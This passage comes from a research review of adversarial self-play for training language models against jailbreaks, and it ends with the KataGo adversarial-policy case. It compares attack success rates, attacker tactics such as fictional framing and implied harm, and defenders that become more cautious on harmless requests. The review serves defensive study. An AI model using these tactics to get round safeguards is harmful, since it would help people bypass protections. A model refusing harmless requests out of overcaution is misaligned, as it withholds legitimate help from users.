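| Harmless but suspicious requests answered | 99.2 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 comparisons won | 36.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 35.5 | 38.1 |
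| Prompts with every formatting instruction followed | 80.4 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 74.6 | 74.3 |

The last two columns matter most, because without fine-tuning both defenders became much worse at conversation. With fine-tuning, the self-play defender still did clearly better on disguised requests, but the two did equally well on DAN. Fine-tuning raised the self-play defender's attack success rate on all four tests and changed the fixed defender's much less. Fine-tuning moves a model back towards its earlier way of answering, and the self-play defender had probably moved further from it.

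Liu and colleagues report a 17.33% improvement in robustness for the fine-tuned comparison. This seems to be the average relative change across eleven tests, since the same calculation on the published rates gives 17.25%. More than half of it comes from one test of plain harmful requests, where the rate fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. The average improvement over the other ten tests is 9%.

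The pattern is similar on the other models. These are the results with fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed | DAN, self-play | Harmless answered, fixed | Harmless answered, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
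| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for all five models, but slightly worse on DAN for four of them. Every self-play defender also answered fewer of the harmless requests that look suspicious. The difference is small for most models but almost nine points for the Llama model without refusals, so that model's large gain in safety comes partly from being more cautious in general.

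Self-play's lead on WildJailbreak is smallest for the ordinary Llama model, perhaps because its attacker often refused to attack. In a sample of its outputs, the attacker refused to write 25% of the attacks, compared with about 0.1% for the Qwen models. The lead is under five points and may also be due to chance, since the WildJailbreak rate had a standard deviation of eight points across eight checkpoints of the Llama model without refusals.

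The type of opponent made little difference to general ability. Qwen2.5-14B's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within a point of the untrained model's, whether it trained through self-play or against a fixed adversary. Both fine-tuned defenders lost about six points on following formatting instructions. In conversation, self-play led to higher scores than a fixed adversary for two of the five models and lower scores for three.

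Self-play needed no extra GPU memory. Without fine-tuning, it took 44 to 48% longer, adding 52 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B and 41 minutes on Qwen2.5-7B. With fine-tuning, the two Llama runs took about the same time, while self-play on Qwen took 15% longer.

A defence without a learning attacker can also get results of this kind. Liu and colleagues tested one called Circuit Breaker, which changes a model's internal representations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the DAN rate to 5.0%, compared with 21.3% for self-play with fine-tuning, and did better in conversation, but harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests were more common (31.2% compared with 19.2%). On Qwen2.5-7B, it had almost no effect, whereas self-play worked on both models with the same settings.

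### Attackers that adapt to the defender

Liu and colleagues also tested their defenders against three automated attackers. PAIR revises a single request, AutoDAN evolves readable attacks by selection, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The attack success rates before and after self-play with fine-tuning were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
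|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

All nine rates fell, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 62 to 80% of its harmful goals. The X-Teaming test used only 50 goals, so the drops on the two larger models amount to four and five goals and could be chance. Self-RedTeam trains on single-turn exchanges, so its defender never trains against an attack that builds up over a conversation.

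Wen and colleagues repeated the X-Teaming test on Qwen2.5-7B and counted a goal as reached if any of ten attempts succeeded. The attack success rate was 94.9% for the untrained model, 89.9% for Self-RedTeam and 85.4% for their own method, MAGIC. This measure can understate a defender's progress, because the defender has to withstand all ten attempts. But the share of individual attempts that succeeded also fell very little with Self-RedTeam, from 50.7% to 50.4%, while MAGIC lowered it to 43.0%.

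Self-RedTeam did better against single-turn attackers in Wen and colleagues' tests. It lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 47.8% to 30.3%, and lowered the rate for TAP, which searches through a tree of possible attacks, from 63.8% to 40.0%. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters random characters in the request and needs no training, was about as good as Self-RedTeam against PAIR, but it gave little protection against TAP and made AutoDAN more successful.

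These tests show that self-play makes a model harder to attack than it was before. They don't show whether a learning opponent is better than a fixed one, because neither team reports how a defender trained against a fixed opponent performs against these adaptive attackers.

### Whether the judge explains the gains

If the same judge supplies the reward and scores the tests, its mistakes can look like robustness. Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that this didn't happen.

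They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, as judge, and evaluated it with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes, this model should have scored worse than the one trained with WildGuard. It did better on eight of eleven measures, tied on one, and did slightly worse on the two that test whether it answers harmless requests. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come from exploiting one classifier's peculiarities, though they could still have come from exploiting mistakes that both classifiers make.

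Their second argument is that other judges scored the adaptive attacks. GPT-4o scored the X-Teaming attacks, and a classifier made for HarmBench scored the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks. This argument is stronger because Wen and colleagues, a separate team, used GPT-4o to judge the single-turn attacks and still found lower success rates after self-play.

The third argument is weaker. Liu and colleagues say that four of their test sets, XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, rely on predefined labels instead of a classifier, and that self-play improved the results on all of them. But a predefined label only records whether a request is harmful. Judging whether the model refused is a separate step, and their appendix describes sending the answers to a "harmfulness or refusal classifier". The results also didn't improve everywhere, since on StrongREJECT the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1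 8B handled safely fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

Two teams also got different results for Self-RedTeam on DAN. Liu and colleagues found that it cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 39.0% to 22.2%, but Wen and colleagues measured a fall from only 32.7% to 32.3%. Wen's team used a published Self-RedTeam model and a different classifier, so the classifier, the model or the test settings could explain the difference.

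The first two checks make it likely that self-play improves on the untrained model. Neither includes the Defender-Only baseline, so they provide no evidence about self-play's lead over fixed training. On the four test sets with predefined labels, the two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B differ by less than one percentage point.

### What else differed between the two defenders

The baseline that Liu and colleagues describe as training on static attacks seems to have trained on plain harmful requests. According to their appendix, all the seed requests come from the plain part of WildJailbreak, and only the setups with an active attacker rewrite them. If so, the attacker had rewritten half of the requests that the self-play defender received, while the baseline defender received no disguised requests.

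This would explain why the fixed defender handled plain harmful requests almost perfectly but did badly on disguised ones. It fell furthest behind on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, which use tactics from real conversations. The self-play attacker did a similar task when it rewrote plain requests from the same dataset. Training on a stored set of disguised requests might have closed part of the gap without a learning opponent.

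Self-play also changes the source of the requests, because the defended model writes half of them. Liu and colleagues have no run with a frozen copy of that model as the opponent, so they can't separate this change from the effect of the opponent's learning.

The extra training examples in self-play are probably a smaller problem than they first appear. Suppose a step begins with 100 seeds. The fixed defender answers all 100. In self-play, the network writes 50 attacks and gives 100 answers, for a total of 150 training examples, which matches the 50% increase that Liu and colleagues report. On this reading, both defenders practise on the same number of requests, and the extra examples are attacks. Training on these attacks could still help the self-play defender, because the attacker and defender share weights. Giving the baseline 50% more of its plain requests would probably help little,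 because it was already almost perfectly harmless on them in training.

### A frozen attacker compared with a learning one

Wen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on plain harmful requests, against a pre-trained attacker that stayed frozen, and against an attacker that kept learning. The results were as follows, in per cent:

| Training | Harmful answers, disguised requests in WildJailbreak | Harmless but suspicious requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 comparisons won |
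|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain harmful requests | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Learning attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The defender trained against the learning attacker gave more harmful answers than the one trained against the frozen attacker. But it was more useful, as it answered more harmless requests on both tests and remained about as good at conversation as the untrained model.

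Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight a developer gives each kind of error. If harmful and harmless requests count equally, the two defenders are practically tied on WildJailbreak, with 89.5% handled correctly after training against the frozen attacker and 88.5% after training against the learning one. The results on XSTest and in conversation then favour the learning attacker. A developer who cared mainly about preventing harmful answers would prefer the frozen attacker.

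The reward may explain the difference. The attacker is rewarded when the defender refuses a harmless request, so a learning attacker can find such requests, and the defender then learns to answer them. A frozen attacker keeps writing the same mixture of requests even if the defender has become too cautious. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite, with self-play making the defender safer and slightly less willing to answer harmless requests. The difference may come from the baselines, which were both trained on fixed data but had almost opposite faults. Wen and colleagues' baseline, trained on plain requests, gave few harmful answers but refused half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Liu and colleagues' baseline, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that also seems to have trained on plain requests, answered 98.5% of the harmless ones but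 gave harmful answers to 59.4% of the disguised ones. Liu and colleagues included harmless requests in training, while Wen and colleagues mention only harmful ones for this baseline. The two teams also used different judges and rewards.

Wen and colleagues' comparison is also limited because they report no repeated runs and used the same classifier to supply the training reward and score the WildJailbreak test. Wallace and colleagues compare learning and frozen attackers in their work on GPT-Red, where the attacker trains against many models at once.

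### Co-training with a prepared attacker

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a Microsoft study, gives as much weight to the attacker's initial strength as to its ability to learn. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen GPT-4.1, starting with single requests and then moving to conversations of up to five turns. Like MAGIC, it uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each output with others from the same input. The attacker gets separate scores for the harm it causes and the quality of its request. The program normalises each score before combining them so that neither dominates.

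After this preparation, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench goals with a single request and 91.0% over several turns. A Llama 3.1 8B model with its refusals removed reached only 14.0% with single requests, so willingness to attack is not enough to make a good attacker. A fixed adversary that a developer trains before freezing can therefore be far stronger than an untrained model instructed to attack.

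In the co-training stage, a prepared attacker with 7 or 14 billion parameters faced a Qwen2.5-7B defender that also learned. The results were as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Untrained defender | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| Harmful answers, disguised requests in WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
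| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Harmless but suspicious requests answered | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

The developers conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. The defender trained against the larger attacker gave fewer harmful answers on all four tests. However, its rate of answering harmless requests that look suspicious was also almost seven points lower, so some of the improvement may again be due to caution.

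The developers also ran their method three times with the attacker's preparation and three times without it. Without the preparation, the average WildJailbreak rate rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. The standard deviation between the unprepared runs was 16.9 points, so three runs are too few to establish this increase, which the developers call sharp. The rise on HarmBench, from 4.9% to 7.1%, was smaller but more consistent.

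Their explanation is that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. If neither player has prepared, the defender soon wins almost every exchange and has little left to learn from. Irving and colleagues argue that two equal players automatically give each other tasks of the right difficulty. This explanation complicates their argument, because two copies of one model can start with equal knowledge and still be unevenly matched.

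None of the defenders in *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained against a prepared attacker that then stayed frozen. The results therefore show that co-training with a strong attacker works, but not how much the attacker's continued learning contributes. The paper also compares its defenders with the results Paulus and colleagues reported for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, but that comparison is unreliable because the same untrained model had a WildJailbreak rate of 69.6% in their tests and 85.9% in this paper's.

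### Whether the opponent's origin matters

No published experiment appears to have compared a learning opponent that starts as a copy of the defender with one from another model family while holding everything else constant. Liu and colleagues' argument for using a copy is therefore untested, as is the opposite idea that a model from another family would find weaknesses a copy misses.

The existing studies vary factors other than the attacker's origin. Shen and colleagues list five methods that train an attacker and defender together for safety, and group them by whether the two roles share a network. In both AdvGame and *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker comes from the defender's own model family.

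Some indirect evidence suggests that whether the attacker starts as a copy of the defender or as a different model may matter less than one might expect. The 14B attacker that trained against GPT-4.1 over several turns also succeeded on 82 to 93% of goals against Phi, Llama and Gemma models, which it had not trained against. If models from different developers share so many weaknesses, both kinds of attacker could often train the defender on the same ones.

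The DAN results are weak evidence in the other direction. MAGIC first trained its attacker on a collection of outside attack strategies, and its Qwen2.5-7B defender had a DAN rate of 4.3%, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam in the same test. The outside strategies may have helped, but AdvGame reached 10.3% on its own test without training on them first, so other parts of the methods could explain the difference.

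A direct test would need attackers of similar initial strength. If a developer replaced the copy with a more capable model from another family, the defender might improve simply because the attacks were harder. This seems to have happened when Microsoft's researchers moved from a 7B to a 14B attacker within one family.

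## Which opponent finds more kinds of failure?

An attacker can succeed often without finding many kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues found that their self-play attacker spread its attempts more evenly over different tactics than an attacker trained against a frozen defender. But in two other 2026 studies, attackers narrowed their range of attacks even though the defender was learning too.

### How researchers measure variety

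Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail, so researchers measure how varied the attacks are instead:

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Words or phrases that attacks share | One tactic in new words looks like several |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness of the attacks' meanings, which another model represents as vectors | A new topic can look like a new tactic |
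| Perplexity under the base model | How improbable the starting model finds an attack | Nonsense scores high, and so do many copies of one unusual attack |
| Tactic counts | Labels from a fixed list | Tactics that aren't on the list, and combinations of tactics |

Measured diversity also depends on how it is calculated. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) measures overlap between single words, which ignores their order. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that attacks with varied embeddings may still have the same style or seek the same category of harm. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that length also affects the distance between embeddings. For an untrained attacker, the average distance between attacks on the same goal was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third. An attacker that starts writing longer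 attacks can therefore seem less varied than it is.

A count of tactics should also reflect how evenly the attacker uses them. If tactic i makes up a share pᵢ of the attacks, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and the effective number of tactics is 2^H. Five equally common tactics give an effective number of 5. If one of the five makes up 96% of the attacks and the others 1% each, the effective number is 1.25.

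### Self-play compared with a frozen defender

Liu and colleagues compared their self-play attacker with an "Attacker-Only" baseline, which trained against a frozen defender. They sampled about 250 attacks from each near the end of training, using the same seed requests. GPT-4o labeled each attack with its dominant tactic from the list of 35.

| | Frozen defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
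| Entropy | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker with the frozen defender nearly always placed the request in a detailed story or setting. The self-play attacker did this in 27.6% of its attacks, used softer wording in 29.8%, and implied the harm without stating it in 24.4%. The gap was smaller for harmless seeds, where the effective numbers were 3.3 and 4.9.

Self-play made the attacker's use of tactics more even, but it probably didn't increase the number of tactics. The self-play attacker's five most common tactics account for 99.2% of its attacks in the sample. That leaves about two attacks, so it used at most seven tactics. The other attacker's published shares and entropy imply that it used at least seven. Evenness matters for training because a defender learns little from a tactic it rarely encounters. But a developer searching for weaknesses may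 need to see each tactic succeed only once.

The labels also cover all the attacks in the sample, including any the defender blocked, so they show how many kinds of attack each player tried. Some of those kinds may never have caused a failure.

The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than the Attacker-Only ones, as measured by embeddings. Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with an untrained attacker, a Llama model without refusals, and found that the self-play attacks were only about 4% more diverse. Much of the 17.8% gap therefore probably comes from the Attacker-Only model losing variety in training.

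Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, even less varied than the Attacker-Only model's. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that co-evolution, "rather than any particular training ingredient", drives the diversity. A defender that keeps learning doesn't seem to be enough to produce varied attacks if the attacker can't plan its rewrites.

The narrower attacker still trained a robust defender. Without reasoning or added fine-tuning, the self-play version of Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 30.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, compared with 27.2% with reasoning and 51.4% for the fixed defender. At 3B, the version without reasoning gave fewer harmful answers than the one with it (31.6% compared with 51.0%), though it also answered fewer harmless requests. The measured variety of the attacks is therefore a poor predictor of the defender's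 robustness.

### Why a frozen target narrows an attacker

An attacker that trains against a frozen defender gets the same reward for a successful tactic however often it uses it. Yun and colleagues show that, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, weighted by β, the attacker's best policy makes each attack's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(expected reward / β). Paulus and colleagues give the same kind of best policy for their defender.

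Suppose an attacker starts with two equally common tactics, A and B, its reward is the success rate, and β is 0.05. Its best policy then depends on what the defender has learned:

| Defender | Success of A | Success of B | Share of attacks that use A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 80% | 60% | 98.2% |
| Has learned to block A | 10% | 60% | Less than 0.01% |
| Has learned to block both | 10% | 10% | 50% |

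Training against a frozen defender leads to mode collapse. The attacker almost stops using tactic B, even though B would work more than half the time. Once a learning defender blocks tactic A, A no longer earns a reward, so the attacker has to switch to B.

This mechanism makes attacks vary over time, but the attacker may still use a narrow range of them at any one moment. The last row also shows that an attacker can look varied because none of its attacks work any more and the penalty pulls it back to its starting mixture. That may partly explain Self-RedTeam's results, because Liu and colleagues sampled the attacks late in training, when the defender won most exchanges.

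An attacker trained against a fixed model can collapse onto very few topics. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which 54.7% of the attacker's output was questions about stealing and another 23.1% was questions about killing.

Yun and colleagues tested whether retraining the defender pushes the attacker towards new weaknesses. Their baseline attacker used GFlowNets, a training method that aims to sample attacks in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best ones. Against a fixed defender, it still tended to settle on a few easy kinds of attack. They compared it with an attacker trained by the same method in rounds that alternated with retraining the defender, and tested each attacker against the defender trained on the other's attacks. Attacks from the alternating rounds succeeded 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the baseline's attacks.

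The defender trained on the alternating attacks had therefore learned to block nearly all of the baseline's attacks, while the defender trained on the baseline's attacks still failed to block many of the alternating ones. The attacker doesn't have to be a copy of the defender, since the method produced the most robust defender in tests with Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. But the method also resets the attacker after each round, so retraining the defender may not explain the whole improvement.

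### Attackers that narrow against a learning defender

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests even though the defender kept learning. The developers tried two methods to keep the attacker's token choices varied. One slightly increased the diversity of the attacks but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. The attacker also earned a separate reward for following the strategy in its instructions, and the defender couldn't reduce that reward by learning to block the attacks.

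Tava reproduced this narrowing with models from different families, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender. In each round, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, so that a change of topic wouldn't count as variety. After twelve rounds, this distance had fallen to 61–63% of the untrained attacker's in the three runs, while first-attempt success against the original defender had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%.

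Some of the lost spread is due to attacks growing longer in all three runs. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the runs kept 68 to 72% of the original spread. The tactics also changed, with hypothetical or fictional framing rising from 14.4% of successful attacks in the first three batches of training to 63.2% in the last three. In two of the runs, the spread rose well above its starting level before falling, so a short experiment could have made co-training appear to increase diversity.

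Tava didn't run the same attacker against a frozen defender, which might have narrowed the attacker's range of tactics further, so these results don't show that a learning defender is useless. The defender may also have learned too slowly. The attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% early in training to 40% at the end, so the tactics it used most were still earning rewards. In Self-RedTeam, the defender had the advantage by the end of training. No experiment has varied the defender's learning speed to test this explanation. Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-Red's attacks collapsed when it trained with a single defender.

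A developer can reward variety directly, even when the target is frozen. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives the attacker a higher reward for attacks that differ from a reference set. This slightly lowered the attacker's success on the kinds of goal used in training and raised it on others, but some settings made training collapse. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead gives the attacker varied example attacks and rewards it for staying close to the one it receives each time.

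### Can a copy find what the model doesn't know?

Liu and colleagues expect a copy to find the model's own blind spots. The opposite worry is that a copy can't propose an attack that depends on something neither player knows. That argument has four premises:

1. The attacker starts with the same knowledge as the defender.
2. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the attacks that the attacker sometimes writes.
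3. Some of the defender's failures depend on knowledge that both players lack, so the attacker almost never writes the inputs that cause them.
4. Nothing else in training supplies that knowledge.

The first premise is true of any exact copy, but the copy can still find failures. A model can often write a request that it then handles badly, and self-play depends on this.

The second premise matters most for rare attacks. Each of Tava's runs generated 36,864 attacks during training. If the attacker writes a certain kind of attack once in a thousand attempts, a run would produce about 37 examples. If the rate is one in a million, a run has only a 3.6% chance of producing any.

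The argument depends most on the third premise, which can't be settled from self-play's own records because the attacks it concerns don't appear in them. The fourth premise is only partly true. Self-RedTeam takes its seed requests from an outside dataset and uses a separate model as its judge, so both bring in knowledge that the players may lack. But the seeds are plain requests, which supply topics more than tactics, and the judge can only label what the players write.

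A direct test would start with a class of attack that people have used successfully against the defender but that an untrained copy of the defender almost never writes. The developer would then train two attackers, a copy and a model from another family, with equal initial success rates and the same number of attempts. If the copy found this class of attack as often as the other model, the worry that self-play misses such attacks would be much weaker.

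### Do other models have different blind spots?

An outside model helps only if its blind spots differ from the defender's. Nobody seems to have measured that difference directly for attacks, but several studies compare the errors models make on ordinary questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. But models from different companies also agreed substantially when wrong, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models, so strong outside models may add less as adversaries than their separate origins suggest.

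Even when models tend to give the same wrong answers, outside models can still find many of another model's failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If the best model was one of the 15, the others correctly answered about five sixths of the questions it missed, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. An attack needs only one attacker with knowledge the defender lacks, even if most of the models are wrong.

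The choice of measure affects how similar two models' failures appear. Suppose two models each get 20 questions wrong, including 10 that both get wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10. Their agreement when both are wrong is 80%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, which gives 8 out of 30, or 27%. That figure is more useful for choosing an opponent because it includes the questions that only one model gets wrong.

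Models from different companies share some gaps. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently. The sample is small, and not all the results were statistically significant. All four studies test whether models can answer questions, which is only indirect evidence about the attacks they can write.

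### What people add, and why novelty isn't coverage

The list's developers took its 35 tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, while the self-play attacker relied on five tactics for nearly all its attacks. The comparison is uneven because it sets a large crowd against one model with a narrow rewriting task. But it fits the DAN results, where self-play had no consistent advantage over fixed training against attacks that people had shared publicly. Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that its attacker's narrow range may also explain its defender's weakness on DAN, and recommends adding varied outside attacks to co-training.

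Liu and colleagues argue that self-play finds "genuinely novel" attacks, citing the attacks' high perplexity under the starting model. The self-play attacks scored 20.00, which means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. With added fine-tuning, the score was 24.74. The paper's main text compares these scores with 8.62 for the Attacker-Only model, but its appendix attributes that figure to the untrained model. If the appendix is right, the figures don't compare self-play with Attacker-Only training, which uses a frozen defender. A model also tends to give its own writing low perplexity, so a change of style alone could raise the score.

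Even a truly new attack shows only that the attacker has moved away from its starting point, not what share of all possible failures it has found. That share can be estimated the way ecologists estimate an animal population from two separate catches. Suppose one attacker finds 30 kinds of failure, another finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. If the searches were independent, the first attacker found about three quarters of all kinds, since it found 15 of the second's 20, so the total is about 40.

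Two copies of one model don't search independently. If they shared 19 kinds instead of 15, the same calculation would give a total of about 32, and the search would look almost complete. The estimate would still omit kinds of failure that neither copy could find, like the weaknesses that human players later found in superhuman Go programs.

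## What did self-play miss in Go?

KataGo, an openly available Go program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers trained a much weaker program that still beat KataGo in almost every game. The weaker program exploited a kind of position that KataGo had not learned to judge in millions of games of self-play.

### How KataGo learned

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that learns only from games against itself. Its neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, a tree search uses both outputs to explore likely continuations. Training moves the probabilities towards the result of the search and the estimate towards the result of the game. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone,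 so the network improves by imitating it. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo, which had already beaten leading professionals.

KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, which Go programmers measure in visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated the strength of the version they attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which had learned from about 57 million games. Without search, it played like a weak professional, and above 128 visits per move it was superhuman. With 512 visits, its rating was about 4,500, while the best human's was 3,845. At those ratings, KataGo would be expected to win about 98% of their games.

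These ratings link results between different programs, so they assume that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. "Superhuman" therefore describes KataGo's strength against opponents who play ordinary Go.

### A weak program that beats a strong one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies.

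The adversary began with random weights, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of just getting stronger at Go. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, this adversary lost every game.

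They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a second adversary with a different method. It also worked against KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation and less than 2% as many games as training KataGo. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40.

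This adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even novices can beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### The position that KataGo misjudges

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary sets up a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures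 the ring.

Extra search doesn't reliably correct the mistake. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, each the last point at which it could still have won. Given a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's moves. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

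People can use the method too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that someone else had set up, the strongest program then available on the public server. The expert even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

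### Why neither copy found it

Self-play trains a program on the positions that arise in its own games. If a weakness is easy to exploit, one copy soon exploits it and the other learns to defend. The ring weakness is harder to discover because exploiting it takes many moves of preparation, and a program that evaluates the ring as safe rates those moves as bad.

Suppose KataGo estimates a 1% chance of winning if it tries to surround its opponent's ring, when the true chance is 99%, and correctly estimates a 50% chance if it plays an ordinary move. Its search picks the ordinary move, the ring survives, and the game provides no evidence that the first estimate was wrong. The copy it plays against makes the same mistake, so neither plays towards the capture that would correct it. An occasional random move probably wouldn't help, because the attack needs a long series of moves that KataGo rates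 as poor.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Nobody has tested this directly by training KataGo another way, but two of their results fit the explanation.

Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's own weights and trained it only to beat the frozen original. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved. This is close to a direct test of whether a copy can find the original's blind spots. But they ran the experiment only once and can't rule out that the copy would have improved later.

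In the other, they trained two new Go programs by self-play and tested them against ring attacks throughout training. The weakness appeared early and grew as the programs became stronger. More self-play of the same kind didn't correct the weakness, at least over the length of these runs.

### Defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developers tried to correct the fault within self-play. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, so that both copies had to play it out. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest version, even when KataGo used just 32 visits per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move. The retrained adversary still used a ring attack, but it built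 the ring slightly differently.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | A trick without a ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
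| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| More attack positions in self-play, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| More attack positions in self-play, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
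| A different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

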